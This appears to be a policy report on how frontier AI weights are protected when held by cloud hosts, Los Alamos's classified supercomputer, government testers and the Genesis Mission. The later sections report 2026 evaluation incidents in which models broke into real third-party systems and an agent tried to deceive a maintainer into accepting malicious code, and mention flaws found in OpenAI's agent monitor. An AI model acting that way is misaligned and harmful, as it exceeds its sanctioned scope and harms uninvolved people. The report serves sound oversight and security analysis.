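Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer text. Version 3.4 does not define an insider or list the attackers ASL-3 covers, and it no longer includes the sentence on partners' environments. The promise to maintain ASL-3 protections presumably carries the old requirements forward. A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Neither provision settles whether a cloud host's staff count as insiders.

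### Confidential computing

A developer can reduce how much it has to trust a host. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but the processor has to decrypt them before it can run the model, and an administrator who controls the machine can then copy its memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to keep the weights hidden from the host even while the model runs. It works in this order:

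1. **Encrypted memory.** The processor sets aside a secure enclave and encrypts what the enclave writes to main memory. The key stays inside the chip. The host's operating system can start or stop the enclave, but if it reads the memory it sees only scrambled data. AI models also need graphics chips, so the processor and the graphics chip set up an encrypted connection between them.
2. **Attestation.** As the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hash with a secret key tied to the hardware. The developer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software it approved. The signed report also contains a random number that the developer has just sent, so the host can't replay an old report.
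3. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the developer's own server sends the key that decrypts the weights. It locks this key so that only that enclave can open it. The enclave decrypts the weights and begins to answer users' requests.

The host therefore stores a file that it cannot read. If the host changes the software, the hash changes and the developer's server will not release the key. The developer can also prevent new sessions by no longer issuing keys. The technique applies directly to Habryka's scenario because it does not require the developer to trust the host's administrators.

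Memory encryption and attestation do not fully protect weights from an attacker with physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a cheap device between a server's memory and its main board and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and from those patterns the researchers recovered secret keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can forge an attestation report and obtain the weights on an unprotected machine. Chip makers generally exclude such attacks from what they promise to prevent. A host's own technicians could install the device unnoticed much more easily than a burglar could.

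The method has other limits. The enclave runs any program the developer approved, even one with a flaw that leaks the weights. An insider at the developer who controls the key server, or who can get malicious software approved, can defeat the system without touching the host's machines. Users can still misuse the model or train an imitation on its answers. Patterns in timing or power use may reveal some information. Attestation shows what software a chip is running, but by itself does not show which building the chip is in or who can physically reach it.

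It is not public how much of this protects Claude on its hosts' machines. Anthropic has published a paper on the technique, and Habryka took its recommendations as a sign that the data centres did not yet follow all of them. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a study of confidential computing throughout model development as a possible research project, but it chose two others, the isolated-network prototype and a way to verify that answers come from a particular set of weights. The second would help detect a tampered or substituted model but would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

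### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI faces the same question about hosts because it also rents computing power from cloud companies. Google, by contrast, runs its own models largely in its own data centres. Both companies publish frameworks that tie security to a model's capabilities. They revise these frameworks, so the table gives the 2025 editions.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
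|---|---|---|
| What calls for stronger security | A "High" rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A model reaching a "critical capability level", such as serious help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| How strong it should be | OpenAI's own "High" standard, with layered defences, minimal access rights and outside audits | Roughly RAND's SL2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 for greatly accelerating AI research |
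| The most dangerous models | OpenAI would halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards | Roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research |

Google DeepMind sets its targets using RAND's levels, which makes them easier to compare with an outside benchmark. Its targets for the nearer dangers are modest, since SL2 does not cover insider threats. OpenAI's description leaves more room for judgement about which attackers its controls would stop. Google also made its promises conditional on the rest of the industry a year before Anthropic did, writing in the February 2025 edition that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

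### What Europe and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security rules apply to the most capable models. Signatories must define which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They keep a register of the devices and places that hold unreleased weights, encrypt the files, and limit access to the people and software that need it. They also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could reach the weights, and take steps to stop a model from copying itself out of their systems.

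Such a register would have to include a cloud host's machines. The code still lets each company choose its own security goal, so two signatories can comply with different levels of protection.

The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. Signatories must also report serious incidents, such as the exfiltration of weights, normally within five days of learning about them.

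California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the weight security that a large developer must describe in its published framework, but it requires the developer to follow what it published. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. No state inspector routinely examines the security, so the attorney general would probably learn of a breach from an employee or the press.

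Anthropic handles SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a statement in the policy does not automatically become a legal duty in California. In June 2026 the company proposed a stricter incident rule than the state's, under which unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

Governments can also set terms as customers. Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* proposed that governments require two-party control and secure software development from AI companies and cloud providers that want public contracts. Such a rule would bind the host directly, whereas the EU code and SB 53 place their duties on the model's developer.

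## OpenAI's model on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos

In 2025 OpenAI put one of its closed models on a supercomputer that belongs to the US nuclear weapons programme. The machine is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, on a classified network with no connection to the public internet. The laboratory runs it, so OpenAI gave up more control than a developer does when renting machines from a cloud company. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

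### The agreement and the machine

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another o-series model on the Venado supercomputer. O-series models reason through a problem step by step before they answer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that it would move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three U.S. nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it.

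Venado dates from 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with 2,560 NVIDIA chips that combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, and 920 that have only ordinary processors.

On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model. NNSA (2025) issued nearly the same statement but named only the o-series. The planned work included studies of how plutonium ages and of safeguards against biological threats. Staff at the national laboratories already used OpenAI models for hundreds of purposes, but this was the first time the company's reasoning models had run on a government machine of this kind for national security work.

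### How the weights are said to have travelled

The announcements do not explain how o3 reached the machine. The only detailed account is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026. According to Vox, OpenAI's people arrived in May 2025 with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases.

The story is plausible, since someone has to carry a model's files into a computer with no internet connection, but it rests on one article. The reporter, Joshua Keating, visited Los Alamos in January 2026, about eight months after the delivery, and did not say who had told him about it. The article discloses that Vox's publisher has a partnership with OpenAI and states that its reporting is independent. In an online discussion that van der Weij started, one commenter expected most of the relevant facts to be classified and wondered why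 anyone had chosen to make these public.

Locked cases and armed guards make robbery harder, but encryption would matter more. If OpenAI encrypted the drives and sent the key separately, a thief who seized a briefcase could not have used the weights inside. Vox does not mention encryption.

The date of Venado's move is also uncertain. Vox puts it in August 2025 and reports that scientists had first used the system for a wide range of research. On 28 August the laboratory wrote only that the move had happened "earlier this year". Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), a newsletter item from 11 June, described the move as still to come, but it repeated text from January and may have been out of date. If Vox has the order right, the weights arrived about three months before the machine joined the classified network. People without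 a clearance may have been able to log in to Venado during that time, though it is unclear whether o3 was already running.

### What a classified network adds

Users of a classified network must have both a clearance and a need to know. For nuclear weapons data, the clearance is usually the Energy Department's Q clearance. The need to know applies to each piece of information, so a plutonium chemist at Livermore can't read every weapons file at Los Alamos.

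The network is physically separate from the internet, but it extends beyond one building. Livermore is more than 1,000 kilometres from Los Alamos, and classified networks normally link distant sites by encrypted lines. Staff also label and record drives, and review files before they leave. A writable drive connected to a classified computer generally takes on that computer's classification.

These measures stop many ordinary attacks. A hacker abroad who obtains a researcher's password cannot log in, so he needs an insider, physical access to the site, or malicious software carried in on a drive.

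The software on an isolated network can still have flaws. In AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an anonymous US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive systems, and that it found some within hours. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", attributing this to the head of the National Security Agency. But the official told AP that finding the flaws did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. AP did not name the systems, and nothing public connects the tests to Los Alamos.

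### Who could copy the weights at each step

| Step | Who held the weights | Who could copy them | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage at OpenAI | OpenAI and any cloud host it used | OpenAI staff with permission, and perhaps the host's administrators | How many people had permission |
| Export to portable drives | OpenAI | The people who prepared the drives | Whether OpenAI encrypted them |
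| Journey to Los Alamos | OpenAI's couriers, with guards | Anyone who got hold of an unencrypted drive | Who had the key, if there was one |
| Installation | OpenAI, then the laboratory | The people who loaded the files | Whether Microsoft's staff took part |
| Operation on Venado | The laboratory | Administrators, unless a technical barrier stops them | Whether there is such a barrier |
| Use from three laboratories | Los Alamos, as host | Nobody who can only exchange text with the model | What other tools researchers have |

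Exporting the weights to portable drives bypasses egress limits, which are one of the better defences against theft. By restricting how much data can leave a network, these limits can make a large file take months to transfer, but a courier can carry it out in one trip. OpenAI has not published the size of o3 or said which limits applied. At any developer with an egress limit, someone must approve the exception, and a thief who obtains that approval by deception doesn't need to defeat the limit.

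Microsoft's role is unclear. OpenAI called it a partner in the deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that both companies would put the model on Venado. Microsoft may have supplied software, engineers or both.

After installation, Los Alamos had at least physical custody of a copy of the model. Livermore and Sandia, the other two laboratories, have hosted access through Los Alamos. Vox reports that researchers reach the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT, so the two laboratories don't need their own copies to use it.

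The three laboratories send weights to one another in other work. Sandia Lab News (2025) describes a model that they trained jointly while each kept its data on site. After each phase of training, software exchanged the three sets of weights, averaged them into one model and sent it back for the next phase. OpenAI would want the reverse for o3, with the weights staying in one place and the data moving.

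### Risks inside the network

Administrators are the most obvious risk because they install software and restore lost files, so on an ordinary system they can read everything. Clearance investigators look mainly for signs that someone might betray the country or be open to pressure. Their checks are less suited to spotting an administrator who would copy a company's file for a friend at an American competitor. Staff who monitor classified networks for insider threats might notice the transfer, particularly if they know the weights are sensitive.

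The isolated network still needs removable drives for software updates, and would need them for a newer model. Malware has entered isolated networks on USB devices before, so each delivery needs checking. Nobody has said publicly what happened to the drives that brought o3. If Venado was already classified in May, OpenAI's couriers would normally have had to leave behind any writable drive they had connected to it. Otherwise, they could have taken the drives home.

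Maintenance can also expose the weights, because disks, unlike memory chips, keep their contents when the power goes off, and a manufacturer may want a failed disk back. Sites that handle secrets usually destroy failed disks instead, which protects a developer's files as well as the government's.

Backups are harder to track. Keating saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes at Los Alamos holding nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network. If a routine backup of Venado included o3, a copy could remain on tape long after someone deleted the model from the machine. It is not publicly known whether the laboratory backs up the model. A developer that wants every copy destroyed would need to ask specifically about tapes, because an administrator might think only of the running system.

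Vox reports that Los Alamos supercomputers last three to five years on average, so Venado may retire between 2027 and 2029. The laboratory will then have to wipe or destroy every disk that held the weights, which it would do for its own data in any case.

How many people have access to o3 is unknown. Los Alamos alone has about 18,000 employees, though many will have no need for it. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. People who only type questions can't copy the weights, and anyone who collected o3's answers to train an imitation model would have to get those answers off the classified network. Researchers who wanted to fine-tune o3 or examine its internals would need deeper access, and the common tools for such work give the user the full weights.

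### Two sets of secrets

The laboratory and OpenAI each brought something that the other should not be free to take. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* says the laboratories contribute decades of archived scientific data and supercomputers that can generate more. Some of that data comes from the more than 1,000 U.S. nuclear tests carried out before 1992. OpenAI brought its model's weights, which it does not let ordinary customers download.

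The same controls can protect both the model weights and the lab's classified data from outsiders, because a foreign spy would have to get past the same guards and isolated network to steal either.

Those controls work less well between the partners. When OpenAI hosts a model, it can read the logs and close a suspicious account. On Venado, the logs may contain questions about nuclear weapons, so the laboratory cannot simply send them to the company. OpenAI must rely on the laboratory to notice if somebody copies the weights. The agreement provides for cleared OpenAI researchers to advise on safety, and they could in principle inspect the system. But this would give more outsiders access to the laboratory's secrets, and the researchers could not tell uncleared colleagues what they had learned.

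The review of outgoing files has the opposite weakness. Reviewers look for classified information, so they could correctly approve a file of weights that contains none, even though the file is OpenAI's property. The review protects the company only if the laboratory has also told reviewers to stop model weights.

Confidential computing could hide the weights from the laboratory's administrators, but it is awkward to use on an isolated network. The developer's server normally checks a report from the chip and then sends the decryption key, but an isolated network has no connection to that server. OpenAI could place a key server inside the classified network, but the laboratory would then physically control that server too. OpenAI could also send a cleared employee with the key whenever the system restarted. The laboratory would want to inspect any program before it ran near weapons data. OpenAI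 and the laboratory could approve the program together, since the chip's report shows which software is running, but the laboratory would still have to accept weights that it could not examine.

Fine-tuning a model on weapons data could put the government's secrets and OpenAI's in the same file. The model may memorise some of the data, which would make the altered weights too sensitive to return to OpenAI, but they would still contain most of what OpenAI wants to protect. Destroying them would be the only way to fully protect both parties' secrets. Vox writes that records of past nuclear tests are now used to train AI, but it does not report that anyone has trained o3 on them.

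OpenAI chose a different arrangement for the Pentagon in 2026. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that the company serves its models on the department's classified network only through the cloud. OpenAI keeps full discretion over the safeguards, can update the filters, and has security-cleared staff involved. It argued that this made its limits on military use easier to enforce. By the same reasoning, OpenAI has less control over a copy on the laboratory's own machine. The Pentagon, however, depends more on OpenAI and its cloud host than Los Alamos does.

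### Terms that are not public

Neither side has published the contract. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, but did not explain who makes the decision or whether the company can refuse a use. It is also not public:

- how many copies the laboratory may make, and where it may keep them;
- whether OpenAI must supply corrections or newer models, and who installs them;
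- how soon each side must tell the other about a suspected theft or breach;
- whether the laboratory must delete the weights when the agreement ends, and how it would prove that it had;
- whether any of OpenAI's filters run on Venado.

The contract may deal with all of these points. Some of the answers may be classified, and others may be ordinary commercial secrets.

### After o3

OpenAI and the laboratories do not appear to have announced a successor to o3 on Venado, or access for a fourth laboratory, during 2026. OpenAI has signed a memorandum to explore further work with the Energy Department, but the memorandum does not commit OpenAI to another delivery.

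NNSA (2026) announced in July that HPE would build two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, and expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Vox had written that both would debut in summer 2026. One is for weapons research and the other is for less sensitive science, which lost a machine when Venado moved to classified work. NNSA has not named the AI models that the new machines will run.

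The agency is also moving classified work into commercial clouds. Sandia Lab News (2025) reported that a team had set up Microsoft's Azure Secret cloud on the national security network. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced an Amazon Web Services cloud, the first approved to process secret nuclear weapons data across the whole agency. It will run the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science. NNSA did not name a particular model in the announcement.

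NNSA head Brandon Williams says in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that the government can no longer set the pace in AI and uses cloud services to keep up with industry. A model delivered by briefcase is slow to replace, but the new cloud connects laboratories, production plants and other sites. If that cloud held a developer's weights, the developer would have to know which administrators at Amazon and across the weapons complex could access them.

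## Government institutes and contractors that test unreleased models

Los Alamos took a copy of o3 so that its scientists could use it. Testers want to learn what a model can do, often before its release, and they usually don't need a copy for that. There is no public report of a tester losing an unreleased model's weights. However, it became public in July 2026 that several tests had failed in another way, with models targeting the systems of uninvolved third parties.

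### Who tests, and through what kind of access

The main US tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release testing and research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) says developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers can learn little about whether a model could carry out a dangerous request if it refuses.

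The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work and assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It runs tests in its own computing environment. As a "trusted testing partner", it can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking.

Developers also hire or invite private testers. Besides Apollo Research, these include Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, and METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own.

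### Whether any of them holds weights

None of the announcements or published evaluations mentions a transfer of an unreleased model's weights, and some details suggest hosted access. During an incident in July, AISI cut off its staff's access to the most capable models, as one would with an outside service. Anthropic has offered METR "sampling access" for a review, which normally means that METR can send prompts and read the answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because a tester could run its own copy behind an internal service. NIST does not appear to have published the full text of CAISI's agreements.

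Classified tests are the most likely exception. The new US agreements allow them, and a classified network cut off from the internet cannot reach a developer's ordinary servers. The tester would need either a copy of the model inside the network or a cloud service approved for classified information. Which of these CAISI uses is not public.

Protecting a tester's copy of the weights matters little when the model is open. CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, which anyone can download, so a thief would gain nothing new by stealing a tester's copy.

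Deeper access may become more common. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access", including internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate, but does not define "sufficient". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study paid for by Google, rates the risks of each kind of access after consultation with 39 experts. It rates the risk of model theft as medium for a tester who only sends prompts, since distillation is still possible, and high for one who can read the model's internals. Permission to change the internals carries the most risk overall, because a tester could plant a backdoor or remove a safety control. The ratings are indicative, and some of the threats behind them remain theoretical.

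### What a tester has to protect

A tester with hosted access holds no model weights, but its login may give access to a model that the public cannot use, without the usual filters. The people who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission reportedly relied on a contractor's credentials. Hurel and colleagues also cite an August 2025 incident in which attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot supplier, and used them to extract large volumes of data from companies that used Salesforce. The researchers recommend controls such as hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically and a search for dormant accounts after a test ends.

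The model's outputs can be sensitive too. An unfiltered model may produce working attack code, and the record of a test may reveal weaknesses in real systems. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript from its failed tests but held back the others to protect the organisations affected.

Findings need protection for a similar reason. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes the problem. Hurel and colleagues rank evaluation results among the less risky things to share overall, but rate their risk of accidental exposure as high. Test questions can also leak. Scale AI, a contractor, worked with the US centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how much models help with dangerous work. The company says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that it withholds the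 questions because models tend to do too well on tests that have circulated widely.

Who receives the findings is now disputed in the United States. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the results, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre has no permanent head, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It has stopped publishing its research, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what access it gets.

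Finally, the test environment needs protection. A hosted model produces only text, but in a hacking test a program on the tester's side turns that text into commands and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated area of a computer. The model can then explore whatever the sandbox contains. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite the researchers' first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

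Most work on secure access had focused on people. Hurel and colleagues listed misbehaviour by the model itself as a separate category and concentrated on humans who exploit or mishandle access. By the time they published in May 2026, the first of the failures had already happened unnoticed.

### The failed tests of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber evaluations for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published the account on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

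Irregular had supplied the environment. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, carried on when it saw signs that a target was real, whereas a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from so few cases.

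Irregular was also testing models for other developers. Anthropic contacted it on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI of a similar case, in which a model had mistaken a real website for its fictional target. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular also reported related incidents involving other laboratories in the same testing environment. Meta and Google linked cases to Irregular as well. In Meta's case, a model still in development got into a third party's system after a testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu. A mistake at one widely used contractor can therefore affect several rival developers.

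The British case began differently, because AISI had built its own environment and deliberately connected it to the internet so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

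| | Irregular's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the environment | Irregular, which tested models for several developers | AISI |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| The developer's usual filters | Off or reduced | Off |
| What the prompt told the model | That it had no internet access | Which systems it could attack, but not how it could use the internet |
| How the problem came to light | Anthropic's review of old records | An alert about unusual data transfers |

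AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because the evaluation itself had none. OpenAI did not learn that its model was involved until 3 August, six days after the alert. AISI had to review all the runs first, but earlier notice lets a developer check its other testers sooner.

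A tester may also want to separate the models it tests from one another. OpenAI's model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and neither developer could have prevented that through controls on its own model's weights.

### Safe weights and missing safety rules

None of the developers or testers reported that weights had left their intended location. Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to copy itself out or deliberately escape. Anthropic had run the tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox. An egress limit on the servers that hold the weights would have made no difference, because the models only had to send commands through an open connection and did not need to move a large file.

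The developers' safety measures did not apply in the test environments. The public versions of Claude come with filters and monitoring that, according to Anthropic, would have blocked what happened. Testers have good reason to want these off, but without them, the main barrier between a capable model and the outside world is the tester's network, which the developer may never have inspected. At Irregular, each company relied on a barrier that did not exist. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

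A flow-down term that covered only custody of the weights would not have helped, because the testers could have complied with it. The contract would also need to specify who checks the network before a test, who monitors the test and who can stop it. The published guidance said little about these responsibilities. In the RUSI table of controls, Hurel and colleagues assign every technical measure to the developer and most other measures to both sides, but none to the evaluator alone. However, Irregular's tests failed because of how the network was configured, which a developer cannot control when the network belongs to another company.

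It is debatable whether better containment would fully solve the problem. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, because Claude had been wrongly told that nothing it could reach was real. That defence is weaker in the British case. AISI found that an incorrectly written prompt had sometimes led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but some misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The institute has not determined whether the agents understood that they were acting on real people. Either way, testers can't rely on a model to respect limits that nobody has enforced or even stated.

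Containing a model by cutting off its internet access also prevents it from fetching the tools that a real attacker would use, so the test may understate what the model can do. AISI plans to allow only the connections that a test needs. This takes more work than blocking all access but makes the test more realistic.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. In its August update on alignment and security, the company reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also promised to monitor test transcripts more broadly and check its vendors more rigorously. METR was to review the incidents with access to all the transcripts.

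Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards to the environment and began a white paper on how to contain such evaluations. OpenAI announced a review of how it and its testers agree on a test's scope, isolate the test, handle credentials and decide when to stop. While preparing its Astra model, OpenAI also said it would give testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. Testers do not have to follow these recommendations unless their contracts require it.

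AISI made more specific changes to its own practice. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas its cyber tests used to have access by default. The institute is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that the intended solution works. On 1 October it published an update on these security changes and the remaining work. By then it had also found a safer way to study the same behaviour, entirely in simulation. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

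The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking skills in early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It had not released the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not tell whether the framework set any security requirements for the testers themselves.

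### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. These evaluators work inside the company, with its staff and systems, instead of sending prompts from outside. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

AI companies had already given outside testers inside access for short periods. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) mentions an outside tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluators had. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue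 deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR could hardly have learned this from the public versions of the models, because the answer depends on what the agents can access inside each company and who monitors them.

A later exercise makes an even clearer case for embedding evaluators, because it tested a system that an evaluator with only API access could not have examined. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

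But those two people then knew ways around OpenAI's monitoring, which would be useful to a thief or a foreign intelligence service until OpenAI fixed the flaws. An embedded evaluator counts as an insider under CISA's definition, but it is unclear whether one does under Anthropic's own policy. An evaluator who works at both companies would also learn some of each company's methods.

The companies can limit these risks without giving up much scrutiny. An evaluator who studies internal monitoring does not need permission to copy weights, and one who studies the weights can work through a hardened interface like the one RAND proposed for SL3. A company can also require visitors to use the company's equipment, log their sessions and end access on a fixed date. Hurel and colleagues suggest screening evaluators' staff and assessing their organisation's security before access begins. They also recommend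 contract terms that cover data destruction and set a deadline, in hours, for reporting a dangerous capability.

If the company being inspected screens evaluators, it chooses its own inspectors. It could reject a critic on security grounds that no outsider can check, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. The parties could reduce both problems by agreeing beforehand on the permitted grounds for refusal and on the evaluator's right to publish, with only narrow exceptions for security. A body other than the company could do the background checks.

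As of November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published terms for its embedded evaluators or rules for vetting them, so it is not known whether evaluators will be able to access the weights, who will pay them or what they may say afterwards. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but reviewing a report is different from working inside the company. There was also no international standard to draw on when Hurel and colleagues wrote in May.

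## The Genesis Mission and its rules for outside collaborators

The US Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, a national programme that gives laboratories, universities and companies shared use of AI models, scientific data and supercomputers. The department therefore has to write terms for hundreds of outside teams at once, while AI companies and outside testers still negotiate access one arrangement at a time. President Donald Trump started the programme on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. A year later the department had published sample contracts that cover model weights, but it does not appear to have published the uniform security standards that the order requires.

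### What the order requires

The order directs the energy secretary to build a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform. The platform combines cloud computing, supercomputers and experimental facilities, with software for both open and classified systems, according to the Department of Energy fact sheet *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*.

Section 3(b) of the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) says the platform must meet security requirements consistent with its "national security and competitiveness mission", including rules on classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. It does not name a particular standard. Section 3(d)(ii) gave the secretary 120 days to plan how to bring in datasets from universities, other agencies and approved companies, with cybersecurity measures that match the risk. Because that plan concerns incoming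 data, it does not address a model owner's worry that weights could leave the platform.

Section 5(c) is more relevant to weights because it deals with outside partners. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, a law firm's summary, lists the first three of its four main duties. The department must:

- develop standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing;
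- set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use;
- apply uniform data-access and cybersecurity standards to non-federal collaborators, including compliance with export controls;
- establish procedures for vetting and authorising users.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order cannot create new money or legal powers. They add that this order gives specific tasks only to the Energy Department and left open who may use the platform and how the department would vet them. Other agencies have since joined, and the National Science Foundation will spend more than $400 million on 20 testbeds for Genesis experiments, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Those testbeds will not necessarily follow the Energy Department's terms unless the foundation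 adopts them.

### What the department has published

| Requirement | Deadline | What was public by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for bringing in outside data securely | 24 March 2026 | No plan found |
| Demonstration of an initial capability | 21 August 2026 | A video of the platform, shown on 22 July |
| Standard agreements | None | Sample agreements, posted in March and revised in July |
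| Uniform cybersecurity standards for collaborators | None | No separate standard found |
| Vetting procedures | None | Disclosure rules in the sample agreements, but no procedure found for the platform as a whole |
| First annual report | 24 November 2026 | A progress report and a letter, which may not be the required report |

The department may have finished some of this work without publishing it. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that his teams had been simulating AI attacks on their own systems from the start. The annual report goes to the president, and the order does not require the department to publish it. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026) mentions a progress report for the first anniversary and a letter from Gil to researchers, but does not link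 either to the order's requirement.

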